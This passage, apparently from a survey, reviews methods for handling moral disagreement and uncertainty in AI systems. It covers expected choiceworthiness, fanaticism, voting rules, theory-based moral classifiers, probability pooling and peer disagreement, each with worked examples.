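Newer systems learn individual patterns directly from text, without a list of features. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) adds a layer for each annotator's habits to BERT, a language model often adapted to classify text. The combined system learns which moral values each annotator tends to see in a passage. It predicted individual annotations better, and researchers could inspect how it represented each annotator's tendencies, which supports the view that much of the disagreement was a learnable pattern rather than noise. It was less successful at predicting a single aggregated label. The annotators were crowd workers whose politics and demographic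 background were unknown to the researchers, so the researchers could not check whether the learned patterns matched anything the annotators would recognise as their values. Skorski and Landowska had labels from trained annotators, which would have suited this kind of model, but they estimated competence instead.

Jafari and colleagues propose asking expert judges about their values directly. Each expert would declare a clinical framework before rating anything, and the scores for each answer would then be broken down by framework. This avoids inferring groups from verdicts and gives the groups names that clinicians understand. But their own results suggest that experts who declare the same framework can still differ in their values. All three psychiatrists listed "biopsychosocial" among their theoretical orientations, and for A and B it was the only one. Yet A put the avoidance of harm first,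 B cared most about whether a user would go on to seek help, and their average scores differed by 0.43 of a point. The differences that mattered came out only in long interviews. A questionnaire that asked for a school of thought would have put A and B in the same group, so declared frameworks probably need checking against the ratings, for instance with a latent-group model.

Jafari and colleagues have released their ratings, and a hierarchical model of them would be straightforward to fit. Each of the three psychiatrists rated 360 answers, so the model could estimate their individual standards quite precisely, but it could reveal very little about psychiatrists in general. The standard deviation of the three average scores is 0.29 of a point. If the three were a random sample from a profession whose standards followed a bell curve, the 95% interval for the profession's true standard deviation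 would run from 0.15 to 1.8, which on a five-point scale covers everything from near-agreement to deep division. Asking the same three people to rate more answers would hardly narrow that range, because it is wide mainly due to the small number of judges.

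## Models that treat disagreement as uncertainty between ethical theories

Ethicists who judge a case differently may be relying on different ethical theories. A consequentialist judges an act by its outcomes, a deontologist by whether it respects duties and rights, and a virtue ethicist by the character it expresses. An adviser who does not know which theory is correct could assign a credence to each and let all of them affect the recommendation. This approach assumes that people can have credences in moral claims. Like the Dawid–Skene model, it also assumes that there is a right answer, but the unknown is the correct theory rather than the verdict on a single case.

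### From philosophers' votes to credences

One possible source of credences is the 2020 PhilPapers survey, an online questionnaire that 1,785 academic philosophers completed. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* include the answers of 1,741 of them to a question about normative ethics:

| Theory | Accept or lean towards it | Accept or lean towards it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |
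| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |

The first column adds up to almost exactly 100% by coincidence, since philosophers who favoured two theories count twice in it and those who favoured none of the three do not count at all. The second column adds up to only 66%, because a third of the respondents combined theories, proposed an alternative or gave some other answer. If a modeller rescales each column to 100% to get credences, deontology is slightly ahead of consequentialism in the first (0.32 to 0.31) and slightly behind in the second (0.30 to 0.32).

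Even if an accurate count showed that a third of experts accept a theory, much more argument would be needed to give that theory a probability of one third. The survey's organisers did not claim that philosophers' answers are evidence of which theory is true, because they thought it unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth. The respondents also came from every branch of philosophy, and only 23% of the people invited completed the survey. On another question, 26% favoured moral anti-realism, which in its usual forms denies that there are objective moral facts, so it would be odd to treat their answers as evidence of such facts.

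If the votes *are* evidence, Bayes' rule does not turn a share of one third into a credence of one third. Suppose that exactly one of the three theories is correct and that all three start with the same probability. Each philosopher independently chooses the correct theory with probability 0.34 and each of the others with probability 0.33, which is barely better than guessing. Among those who favoured a single theory, 436 chose virtue ethics, 373 consequentialism and 343 deontology. The odds of virtue ethics against consequentialism are then

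(0.34 / 0.33)⁴³⁶⁻³⁷³ = (0.34 / 0.33)⁶³ ≈ 6.6

and against deontology they are about 16, so virtue ethics has a probability of 0.82. If each philosopher were right 40% of the time, virtue ethics would be practically certain.

Neither figure is credible, because philosophers share teachers and reading lists, so their votes are far from independent. But the calculation shows that a credence of one third needs some other justification. A modeller might average the experts' own credences, but the survey did not ask for them. Using its vote shares as that average treats a philosopher who only leans towards a theory as certain of it.

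The credence each theory gets also depends on how the modeller lists the theories. If she divides credence equally among consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, consequentialism gets one third. If she lists act utilitarianism and rule utilitarianism separately, consequentialism gets one half, because it now accounts for two of the four theories. Using survey shares as credences avoids this problem but gives no credence to views that are not on the list. About 34% of the philosophers who answered a further question leaned towards moral particularism, which denies that morality depends on general principles and so does not fit easily into a list of theories that score acts.

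A theory's name also does not determine what its supporters think about a case. A simple consequentialist theory requires the bystander in the trolley problem to push a man in front of the trolley if that is the only way to save the five. In the survey, 532 philosophers favoured consequentialism but only 382 favoured pushing, so at least 150 of the 532 did not favour pushing. A program that gives consequentialism a credence of 0.31 and treats it as requiring the push misrepresents more than a quarter of the philosophers whose support produced that credence.

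### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

Once a modeller has credences, she needs a rule for acting on them. The best-known rule, which MacAskill and colleagues defend, is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Each theory gives every available act a number, its choiceworthiness, and the rule averages these numbers using the credences as weights:

EC(a) = P(T₁) × CW₁(a) + P(T₂) × CW₂(a) + … + P(Tₙ) × CWₙ(a)

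Here P(Tᵢ) is the credence in theory i and CWᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of act a under that theory. The recommended act is the one with the highest total. The formula has the same structure as expected utility, with theories in place of possible states of the world. Martinho and colleagues used it for their transport policies, but replaced the credence with each group's population share.

Suppose that a modeller has turned the 6–4 vote on case C into a credence of 0.6 in T1, a theory that favours the act, and 0.4 in T2, a theory that opposes it. T1 scores acting at +10 and T2 scores it at −20. Both score refraining at 0. Then

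EC(acting) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Refraining has an expected choiceworthiness of 0, so it is the better choice under this rule, even though acting is better under the more probable theory. This can be sensible, because someone who thinks an act is probably fine but might be a serious wrong has a reason to avoid it, much as a homeowner has a reason to insure against an unlikely fire. With these scores, acting is the better choice only if the credence in T1 is above two thirds.

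### Comparing theories

If we halve all of T2's scores, acting gets −10 instead of −20, and its expected choiceworthiness becomes 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = +2. The rule now recommends acting.

Halving T2's scores changes only their unit, like measuring a room in yards instead of feet. Under T2, the act is still wrong, and a wrong that was three times as bad as another still is. The choice of unit doesn't matter within one theory, but the expected value adds T2's scores to T1's, so calculating it requires a rate for converting between their units.

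Rescaling a theory's scores affects the decision in the same way as changing the credence in that theory. For example, halving T2's scores has the same effect as keeping the original scores and lowering the credence in T2 from 0.40 to 0.25. A modeller who cannot fix the exchange rate between the two theories' scores to within a factor of two therefore gains little from estimating credences to two decimal places.

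Some ethical theories share a unit of value. Two utilitarian theories that differ only over whether fish matter can both measure human welfare in the same way, which gives them a common scale. It is much harder to find a common scale for a theory that adds up welfare and one that forbids lying, since there may be no amount of welfare that is equivalent to a lie under the second theory.

### Fanaticism

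Even when all the theories share a scale, one with very high stakes can determine the choice by itself. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two burning rooms. The room on the right contains a collapsed person who will die without help. Four people live in the room on the left, but there is only a 50% chance that they are at home.

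A utilitarian theory favours the left room, where the robot can expect to save two people. A deontological theory treats saving a person in plain danger as an almost absolute duty, and so favours the right room. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in the utilitarian theory.

| | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
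| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, and it would do so even if its credence in the deontological theory were as low as 1 in 9,000. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

Szabo and colleagues prove that expected choiceworthiness is vulnerable to fanaticism in its most extreme form. Given any set of theories, any set of acts and any credence above zero, one can add theories that determine the ranking of the acts while holding no more than that credence in total. The proof works by raising the stakes of the new theories until they outweigh the existing ones. If the existing theories favour one act by an average of D, a new theory with credence k reverses the choice once its stakes exceed D × (1 − k)/k. For a credence of 0.01, that is 99 times D.

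The theorem is about theories that somebody could invent, so it does not show that any theory people actually hold has such stakes. It also assumes that −10,000 on the deontological scale is ten thousand times as bad as −1 on the utilitarian one. In the robot's case, the large numbers only stand in for a strong duty. If the designer had written −10 and −1 instead of −10,000 and −1,000, the robot would have gone left. Szabo and colleagues reply that extreme scores are not always arbitrary choices of number. International law prohibits torture whatever the consequences, and a utilitarian who counts everyone who might live in the distant future can also arrive at enormous numbers.

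An absolute prohibition is even harder to fit into the formula. If a theory gives an act a score of minus infinity, any credence in that theory rules the act out. If there are only two options, and one theory absolutely prohibits the first while another absolutely prohibits the second, both options score minus infinity and the formula cannot rank them.

Szabo and colleagues propose two replacements for the average. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest scores for each act, up to a fixed share of the credence at each end, and averages the rest. With a limit of 10%, the robot ignores the deontological theory and goes to the left. The highest median uses only the middle score, weighting each theory by its credence. They prove that trimming prevents fanaticism only when the fanatical theories' total credence is within the limit, and that the median prevents it altogether.

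The drawback of the median is that any theory with a credence above one half always determines the result. In the example with T1 and T2, acting has a median score of +10, and this would not change even if its score under T2 were −20 million. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest moderate trimming as a compromise.

But trimming can recommend an act that every theory considers worse. The scores below are invented, and the trimming limit is 30%.

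| Theory | Credence | Act X | Act Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 0.25 | −32 | −29 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.35 | −31 | −30 |
| Kantian ethics | 0.40 | −11 | −10 |

All three theories prefer Y, but the method chooses X. For act X, the lowest score comes from virtue ethics, whose credence is within the limit, so the method discards that score and the remaining scores average −20.3. For act Y, the lowest score comes from utilitarianism, whose credence is over the limit, so the method discards nothing and the average is −21.75. The fault arises because the method drops a theory's score for one act and keeps its score for the other. The median does not have this problem.

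### Rankings, votes and common scales

Some theories may rank acts without giving them numbers. Under such a theory, breaking a promise could be worse than keeping it, but asking how much worse would be meaningless. One response is to treat the theories as voters. The version of the Borda rule used for this purpose gives an act one point for every act a theory ranks below it and subtracts one for every act ranked above it. Each theory's points then count in proportion to its credence.

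In the example, if the only options are acting and refraining, acting gets 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 and refraining gets −0.2, so acting wins. If postponing the decision is added as a third option, T1 ranks the options in the order act, refrain, postpone, and T2 ranks them refrain, postpone, act.

Acting: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−2) = +0.4

Refraining: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = +0.8

Now refraining wins, even though both theories rank postponing below it. A designer could therefore change a machine's decision by adding options that the machine would never choose.

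Another reply is to put every theory on a common scale. Kyle Bogosian made this part of a 2017 proposal for machines, which Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, describe in four steps:

1. Merge the theories that already share a scale into one, by averaging their scores and adding up their credences.
2. Give Borda scores to theories that only rank acts.
3. Divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation, so that all the theories have the same spread.
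4. Multiply the results by the credences and add them up.

In the example, the standard deviation is 5 for T1's scores of 10 and 0, and 10 for T2's scores of −20 and 0. Dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation gives acting a score of +2 under T1 and −2 under T2, so its expected value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−2) = +0.4. Halving T2's scores no longer changes the result, because it also halves their standard deviation.

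With only two options, however, this step always puts a theory's scores exactly 2 apart, unless they are tied. The rule then recommends the option with more credence behind it, however much is at stake under the other theories. To avoid this, Bogosian measured the spread over a representative set of acts, so that the present choice could count as more or less important than usual under a given theory. If T1's scores have a standard deviation of 10 over that set and T2's have one of 5, acting gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−4) = −1, and the rule recommends refraining. The result then depends on which acts are in the set. Takeshita and colleagues thought representative acts were too difficult to select and used only the available options.

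Newberry and Ord have developed parliamentary methods, which add bargaining. Each theory is represented by imaginary delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates negotiate before they vote. If T1 has 60 delegates, T2 has 40, and a simple majority wins, T1's delegates have no reason to negotiate. One remedy is to have the delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes.

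Suppose the delegates face two decisions. In the first, acting gains 1 under T1 and loses 20 under T2. In the second, it gains 10 under T1 and loses 1 under T2. Without a bargain, each act has a 60% chance of being chosen, so the expected totals are 6.6 for T1's delegates and −12.6 for T2's. If they agree to refrain in the first decision and act in the second, the totals are 10 and −1. Both sides do better, and neither has to convert the other's units into its own. But the outcome depends on the rules of the negotiation, and the delegates have nothing to trade if there is only one yes-or-no decision.

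The table applies several of these methods to the same example.

| Method | Acting | Refraining | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | −2 | 0 | Refrain |
| The same, with T2's scale halved | +2 | 0 | Act |
| Trimmed mean, 10% limit | −2 | 0 | Refrain |
| Highest median | +10 | 0 | Act |
| Borda rule, two options | +0.2 | −0.2 | Act |
| Borda rule, with postponing as a third option | +0.4 | +0.8 | Refrain |
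| Common spread over the two options | +0.4 | 0 | Act |
| Common spread over a representative set | −1 | 0 | Refrain |

The credences are 0.6 and 0.4 in every row, so knowing exactly how the experts divide between theories would not be enough to determine what a machine should do.

### Machines that combine theories

Bogosian gave two reasons for building moral uncertainty into machines. Engineers, policymakers and philosophers could work together without first agreeing on a theory, and a machine that followed only one theory would probably follow a wrong one, given how many there are. He suggested the share of philosophers who endorse each theory as one possible source of credences.

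*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) applies moral uncertainty to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which acts to choose. If each theory supplies its own rewards and the program averages them, weighted by its credence in each theory, the problem of comparing theories returns, because doubling one theory's rewards has the same effect as doubling the odds in its favour. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) raises a different concern, that reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and errors in moral choices can be disastrous.

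Takeshita and colleagues combined three language models, one each for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They trained all three on ETHICS, a collection of short moral examples. They gave the theories equal credences because the PhilPapers survey showed roughly equal support for them, though they swapped the survey's figures for deontology and consequentialism.

The models represent the theories only loosely. Crowd workers with no special training wrote the examples, and the utilitarian ones concerned only the well-being of the person described, whereas utilitarianism counts everyone affected. For deontology, the score was the model's probability that an act was permissible, which can be very low even for a trivial wrong. For virtue ethics, the model chose the most fitting of 695 character traits, and the act's score was how positive or negative the word for that trait was.

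The researchers tested the system on everyday moral judgements from the same collection:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 76.5% |
| Deontology | 71.5% |
| Virtue ethics | 77.1% |
| All three combined | 82.3% |

The improvement is real, but it provides little evidence about moral uncertainty. A simple majority vote among three classifiers with these accuracies and independent errors would be right 84.5% of the time, whatever they were classifying. Because the system uses equal credences and a common spread, it compares two acts by majority vote among its three models, as long as none of them scores the acts equally. The test also used uncontroversial examples, on which the theories mostly agree, so it did not show how the system would handle ambiguous cases.

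Three doctoral students in philosophy then compared the system with Delphi, an earlier program that had learned from about 1.7 million everyday moral judgements. The system matched the students' judgements on 14 of 16 pairs of examples, and Delphi matched them on 13, which is not a meaningful difference. All three students thought neither program would help an expert in ethics, and two thought neither would help a non-expert. They complained mainly that the programs gave no reasons. Takeshita and colleagues had expected the separate scores from the three theories to serve as a kind of explanation, but they accepted that this had not worked.

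### Credences that depend on context

Szabo and Modgil argue that credences should change with the circumstances. In their example, a robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade, can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin. The insulin might save many more lives if the blockade continues. The robot has little time or computing power, so its forecast about the blockade is unreliable, but it can apply a rule about saving people in immediate danger without any forecast.

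They therefore multiply each credence by a factor between 0 and 1 that measures how well the theory can evaluate a particular act in that situation, and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose the initial credences are 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. For the insulin, utilitarianism gets a factor of 0.1 and deontology a factor of 1:

utilitarianism: 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.40) = 0.13

deontology: 0.40 / (0.06 + 0.40) = 0.87

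For the patient, both factors are 1, so the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. A more cautious version takes the smaller of the factor and the credence instead of multiplying them, and gives 0.2 and 0.8 for the insulin.

The robot now uses different credences for different acts, with a surprising result. In a second example, the two theories are act utilitarianism, which scores the insulin at 1 and the patient at 0, and a two-level utilitarianism that follows rules where it has them, which scores them at 4 and 3. Both theories prefer to save the insulin. After adjustment, the credences are 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin but 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient:

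EC(insulin) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2

EC(patient) = 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61

The robot saves the patient, although both theories recommend against it. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a broad class of methods. They do not regard it as a defect, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, women had higher admission rates than men in individual departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into.

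The comparison is not convincing. The admission rates differ because men and women applied to different departments, but the robot's credences in the two theories cannot depend on which room it is considering. If both theories favour the insulin, uncertainty between them is no reason to choose the patient. An unreliable forecast about a blockade creates uncertainty about a fact, which the robot could represent by lowering the number of lives it expects the insulin to save. That would change the utilitarian scores but not the credences. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and the scores as given, the insulin scores 2.2 and the patient 1.2. If a better account of the uncertainty made both theories favour the patient, the robot would save the patient, but its choice would still agree with both theories.

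Szabo and Modgil's work is mathematical and includes no experiment. They do not claim that people do or should adjust their credences in this way.

### A classifier of ethical theories

In *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained a program that reads a description of a case and divides the case among consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, in shares that add up to 1. The program then gives a probability to each of 15 narrower theories, such as rule utilitarianism, Kantian deontology and the ethics of care.

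The data consisted of 450 cases, 30 for each of the 15 narrower theories. Most came from an existing collection of first-person stories from online forums. Where there were too few for a theory, the researchers used the language model DeepSeek to write more. A domain expert helped them assign each case to one theory. DeepSeek V3 supplied the shares for the three broad theories, and the researchers treated its answers as the true values because it agreed more closely with human annotators than the other models they considered.

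The program's top choice among the 15 theories matched the label in 88.89% of test cases, compared with about 7% for guessing. This accuracy does not measure whether the program reaches morally correct verdicts or predicts what ethicists would decide. DeepSeek wrote some of the cases from descriptions of the theories they were meant to illustrate, so the program may have succeeded partly by recognising how DeepSeek writes about a given theory.

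All the accuracies in the paper are consistent with a test set of 90 cases, of which the full program got 80 right. If so, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 81% to 94%. Aijaz and colleagues report that accuracy fell to 85.56% when they removed the broad theory scores from the input, which they take as evidence that the scores help. With 90 cases, the difference is three answers, which could easily be due to chance.

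The program's output would be a poor substitute for moral credences because it estimates which theory the reasoning in a text resembles. A story in which the narrator worries about consequences will get a high share for consequentialism, but that is no evidence that consequentialism is true. If a machine used these shares as credences, its credence in each theory would change each time someone described a case in different words.

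The spread of the probabilities was also partly the researchers' choice. They found the original output too even and sharpened it with a temperature of 0.6, which reduced its entropy (a measure of how evenly probability is spread) from 1.66 to 0.61. At that temperature, a 0.60 to 0.40 split between two theories becomes 0.66 to 0.34 without any new information about the case.

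## Combining probabilities stated by experts

Ethicists can state the probability that an act is permissible instead of giving only a verdict. One may put it at 0.9 and another at 0.2. If they gave only verdicts, the result would be one vote each way, the same as for two ethicists who leaned only slightly in opposite directions.

Statisticians call combining such probabilities "pooling". Most research on pooling concerns factual forecasts, such as whether the climate will warm or polio will disappear. Applying it to the two ethicists' numbers assumes that the numbers are moral credences and that the question has a correct answer.

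### Three ways to combine two numbers

Linear pooling takes a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, the result is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

Logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling, works on each possible answer separately. It raises each expert's probability to the power of her weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to add up to 1:

permissible: 0.9^½ × 0.2^½ = 0.424

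impermissible: 0.1^½ × 0.8^½ = 0.283

0.424 / (0.424 + 0.283) = 0.60

The remaining method, multiplicative pooling, multiplies the experts' probabilities without first raising them to powers. It gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for "permissible" and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for "impermissible", which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31.

The first ethicist favours "permissible" by 9 to 1, and the second favours "impermissible" by 4 to 1. Logarithmic pooling gives the first more influence because her odds are further from even. It takes the geometric mean of the odds for "permissible", √(9 × ¼) = 1.5, which is a probability of 0.60. Linear pooling averages the probabilities, which differ less in their distance from one half, since 0.9 is 0.4 above it and 0.2 is 0.3 below it.

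Multiplicative pooling multiplies the odds without taking a root, which gives 2.25. Whether this is right depends on where the experts got their opinions, as Dietrich and List (2014) explain in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. If two experts have the same information but interpret it differently, and both say 0.9, there is no reason to go above 0.9, and logarithmic pooling gives 0.9. If each has separate evidence, they know more together than either does alone, and multiplicative pooling gives odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of about 0.99.

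The figure of 0.69 also assumes that both ethicists started from a flat prior. If they started from some other shared prior, each of their numbers already includes it, and the modeller must divide it out once to avoid counting it twice:

pooled odds = (odds of expert 1 × odds of expert 2) / prior odds

Suppose both ethicists started with a probability of 0.2. The pooled odds are then 2.25 / 0.25 = 9, which is a probability of 0.9. This makes sense because the first ethicist has found evidence that raised her probability from 0.2 to 0.9, and the second has found nothing to change hers. If both had started at 0.9, the pooled probability would be 0.2.

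Logarithmic pooling suits an ethics committee better than multiplication when the members have read the same file and know the same arguments, because most of their information is shared. When only some members of a panel share a piece of information, neither method is right. Dietrich and List think linear pooling is defensible as a fair representation of the experts' opinions, but not as a way to make the best use of their evidence. On that view, 0.55 summarises the panel's opinions, while 0.60 and 0.69 are competing estimates of the probability that the act is permissible.

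### The supra-Bayesian method

A supra-Bayesian is a decision maker who treats the experts' probabilities as data. She starts with her own prior for the claim M that the act is permissible, and asks how likely the experts would be to state these numbers if M were true and if it were false:

P(M | p₁, p₂) ∝ P(p₁, p₂ | M) × P(M)

Suppose she has a flat prior and thinks the first ethicist says "0.9" too freely. She expects to hear it in 30% of cases where the act is permissible and in 10% of cases where it is not. The statement then multiplies her odds that the act is permissible by 3 instead of 9. If she takes the second ethicist's 0.2 at face value and treats the two statements as independent, her odds become 3 × ¼ = 0.75, a probability of 0.43. All three pooling formulas gave a probability above one half.

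She can also allow for the experts' tendency to make the same mistakes. Suppose she would accept either number if she heard it alone. Suppose also that, given the correct verdict, the logarithms of the experts' odds follow bell curves with equal spread and a correlation of r. Then

log(pooled odds) = [log(9) + log(¼)] / (1 + r)

With no correlation, the probability is 0.69, as in multiplicative pooling. It falls to 0.63 with a correlation of 0.5 and approaches 0.60, the logarithmic pool, as the correlation approaches 1. The survey *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) describes a similar model for estimates of continuous quantities, in which the decision maker must know how the experts' estimates vary together.

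The method follows directly from Bayes' rule, but Dietrich and List point out that the decision maker needs a probability for every combination of statements the experts might make, and that it is unclear where these probabilities would come from or how a group could agree on them. The calculation is also computationally intractable in full generality, according to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021). A weather forecaster's record could show how often the events to which she assigns a probability of 0.9 occur. A modeller could try to estimate an ethicist's reliability from her past verdicts, but only by making the assumptions of the Dawid–Skene model.

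### Updating, regrouping and independence

Linear and logarithmic pooling respond differently to new evidence. Suppose both ethicists learn something that is four times as probable if the act is permissible as if it is not. Their probabilities rise from 0.9 to 0.97 and from 0.2 to 0.50. Linear pooling of these updated probabilities gives 0.74, but pooling first and then updating the 0.55 gives 0.83. Logarithmic pooling gives 0.86 in either order. Statisticians call this independence from order external Bayesianity. Without it, somebody could influence the result by choosing whether to disclose the evidence before or after pooling.

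Multiplicative pooling gives 0.90 if the modeller pools the ethicists' probabilities before updating on the evidence, and 0.97 if the ethicists update first, because the same evidence then counts twice. The order does not matter when only one expert learns something, and the result is 0.90 whether she updates before pooling or the group updates afterwards.

Regrouping is a different test. "Permissible" covers acts that are required and acts that are merely optional, so a questionnaire could offer three answers:

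| | Required | Optional | Impermissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicist 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ethicist 2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Linear pool | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The two ethicists' totals for "permissible" are still 0.9 and 0.2, and the linear pool's total is still 0.55. The logarithmic pool's total has fallen from 0.60 to 0.48, so the more detailed questionnaire has reversed that pool's answer. The total fell because the ethicists disagree about which kind of permissible act it is, and logarithmic pooling penalises any answer to which either expert gives a low probability. Multiplicative pooling has the same weakness.

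To stay consistent under regrouping, linear pooling must use the same weights for every question, even though a committee might want to follow the clinician on medical questions and the philosopher on moral ones. If ethicist 1 alone set the probability of "required" and ethicist 2 alone set that of "impermissible", those two probabilities would add up to 1.6, which is more than 1.

The rule also discards information about the experts. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives the example of a man who asks two professors of political science whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and how likely it is that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. A professor who took the extraterrestrial idea seriously would lose all credibility about Nixon's address, but with fixed weights, this answer does not change the pooled probability of where he lives.

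The third test is whether pooling preserves independence. Suppose the ethicists must also estimate whether a patient has misunderstood her prognosis and whether her family has put pressure on her. Both ethicists treat the two facts as independent, but the first gives each a probability of 0.9 and the second gives each 0.2. The linear pool gives each fact a probability of 0.55 and gives both together 0.425, whereas independence would require about 0.30. If the committee then learns that the family did put pressure on the patient, the pooled probability that she has misunderstood rises to 0.77, even though neither ethicist sees a connection.

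Someone unsure which expert to believe would reason this way. The family pressure fits the first ethicist's expectations better, so it makes her other estimates more credible. The same effect explains the earlier figure of 0.83. After updating, the first ethicist has about 70% of the weight because she gave the new evidence a higher probability.

If experts agree that two facts are independent, logarithmic pooling keeps them independent, but it does not preserve every pattern of independence the experts agree on. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) examines what happens when experts agree on the arrows of a Bayesian network but disagree about the probabilities. If one cause has two effects, as when a power failure can disable both a trolley's brakes and its horn, the logarithmic pool keeps the same arrows. If two unrelated causes share an effect, the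 pool generally makes the causes dependent.

| | Linear | Logarithmic | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same result if shared evidence arrives before or after pooling | No | Yes | No |
| Same result if one expert's private evidence arrives before or after pooling | No | No | Yes |
| Same result if answers are regrouped | Yes | No | No |
| Keeps agreed independence | No | In some networks | In some networks |
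| Leaves a unanimous opinion unchanged | Yes | Yes | No |

### The impossibility results

With three or more possible answers, linear pooling is the only method that respects unanimity and is consistent under regrouping. Linear pooling fails the test of shared evidence, so no method passes all three tests unless it copies one expert. Pennock and Wellman cite another proof, for five or more outcomes, about rules in which the relative probability of two outcomes depends only on what the experts said about those two. No such rule preserves every independence on which the experts agree, except copying one expert.

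These theorems matter only if the properties they concern are desirable. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, argues that pooling opinions before updating them should sometimes give a different result from updating them first. For example, Alice gives a probability of 0.9 to there being no outbreak of a disease and 0.1 to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. An outbreak then occurs, so Alice becomes certain that it is mild, while Bob remains certain that it is severe. Someone who sees only these new opinions would weight them equally and give "severe" a probability of 0.5. Someone who had also seen the earlier opinions would trust Alice less, because she had thought an outbreak unlikely. An equal-weight linear pool of the earlier opinions, updated on the outbreak, gives "severe" a probability of 0.91.

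Yang therefore weakens the requirement. If the experts had agreed on how probable the evidence was, pooling their probabilities before updating on it must give the same result as pooling them afterwards. Linear pooling meets this condition. Yang also proves that requiring the same result even when the experts had disagreed about the evidence, combined with two assumptions about respecting their shared preferences between acts, forces the decision maker to follow one expert in everything.

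Dennis Lindley made a more general objection, as did Christian Genest and James Zidek, whose *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986) is a classic survey of pooling. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) summarises their argument as being that a pooled probability is not any one person's belief, so it need not behave like one. This is a reasonable defence when the number only summarises a panel, but a weaker one when a doctor is going to act on the number, because she then treats it as her own belief.

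Experts may also state numbers that violate the rules of probability. An ethicist might give 0.5 to "permissible" and 0.1 to "impermissible" without noticing that they should add up to 1. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, compares two repairs. Adding the same amount to both numbers gives 0.7 and 0.3, and multiplying both by the same amount gives 0.83 and 0.17. Suppose a colleague says 0.2 and 0.6, and the modeller weights the two experts equally. If she repairs by adding, the linear pool for "permissible" is 0.50 whether she repairs before or after pooling. If she repairs by multiplying, it is 0.54 when she repairs first and 0.50 when she pools first. With logarithmic pooling, the order matters if she repairs by adding but not if she repairs by multiplying. She should therefore choose the repair for which the order does not matter under her pooling rule, or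 ask the ethicists to correct their own numbers.

### Disagreement between moral peers

Experts may also revise their opinions when they hear each other's. Philosophers discuss this mainly for epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) review the debate in *Opinion Pooling*, using an example about splitting a restaurant bill that David Christensen made standard. One diner calculates each share in her head and gets $43. Her friend, equally good at arithmetic, gets $45.

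Christensen, a conciliationist, thinks the diner should move towards her friend's opinion and treat the two answers as equally likely. He also thinks she must explain the disagreement without relying on the reasoning in dispute. Otherwise she could always say her sum was correct and so her friend must have made a mistake. Adam Elga's equal weight view implies the same. If she thought beforehand that they were equally likely to be right, their disagreement alone is no evidence that she is the better judge.

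On steadfast views, someone who disagrees with a peer may keep her opinion in at least some cases. Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that the two opinions cancel out as evidence and leave only the original evidence, so whoever reasoned correctly from it can keep their opinion. He later took the weaker position that a peer's opinion does count, but the original evidence may outweigh it. Jennifer Lackey gives the example of a colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4. The sensible conclusion is that something is wrong with the colleague, but Christensen's ban on using the disputed reasoning seems to rule out that conclusion.

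The dispute is partly about whether evidence ever permits more than one reasonable credence. If it does, 0.9 and 0.2 could both be reasonable for the same case, and neither ethicist would need to change their credence. If only one credence is reasonable, at least one of them has made a mistake, but we still don't know which. Even the equal weight view does not determine a single credence. Splitting the difference linearly gives 0.55, but Elkin and Pettigrew leave open whether the view's defenders would accept another equal-weight method, such as the one that gives 0.60.

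These views all depend on knowing who one's peers are. The diners can compare past bills and check this one with a calculator. Sarah McGrath stresses that moral judgement has no such independent check, so it is hard to tell who is good at it. Elga deals with moral disputes by looking at related questions. In his example, two friends disagree about abortion and many connected issues. Each thinks the other is wrong about most of those issues, so neither regards the other as a peer on abortion, and the equal weight view does not require either to change their opinion.

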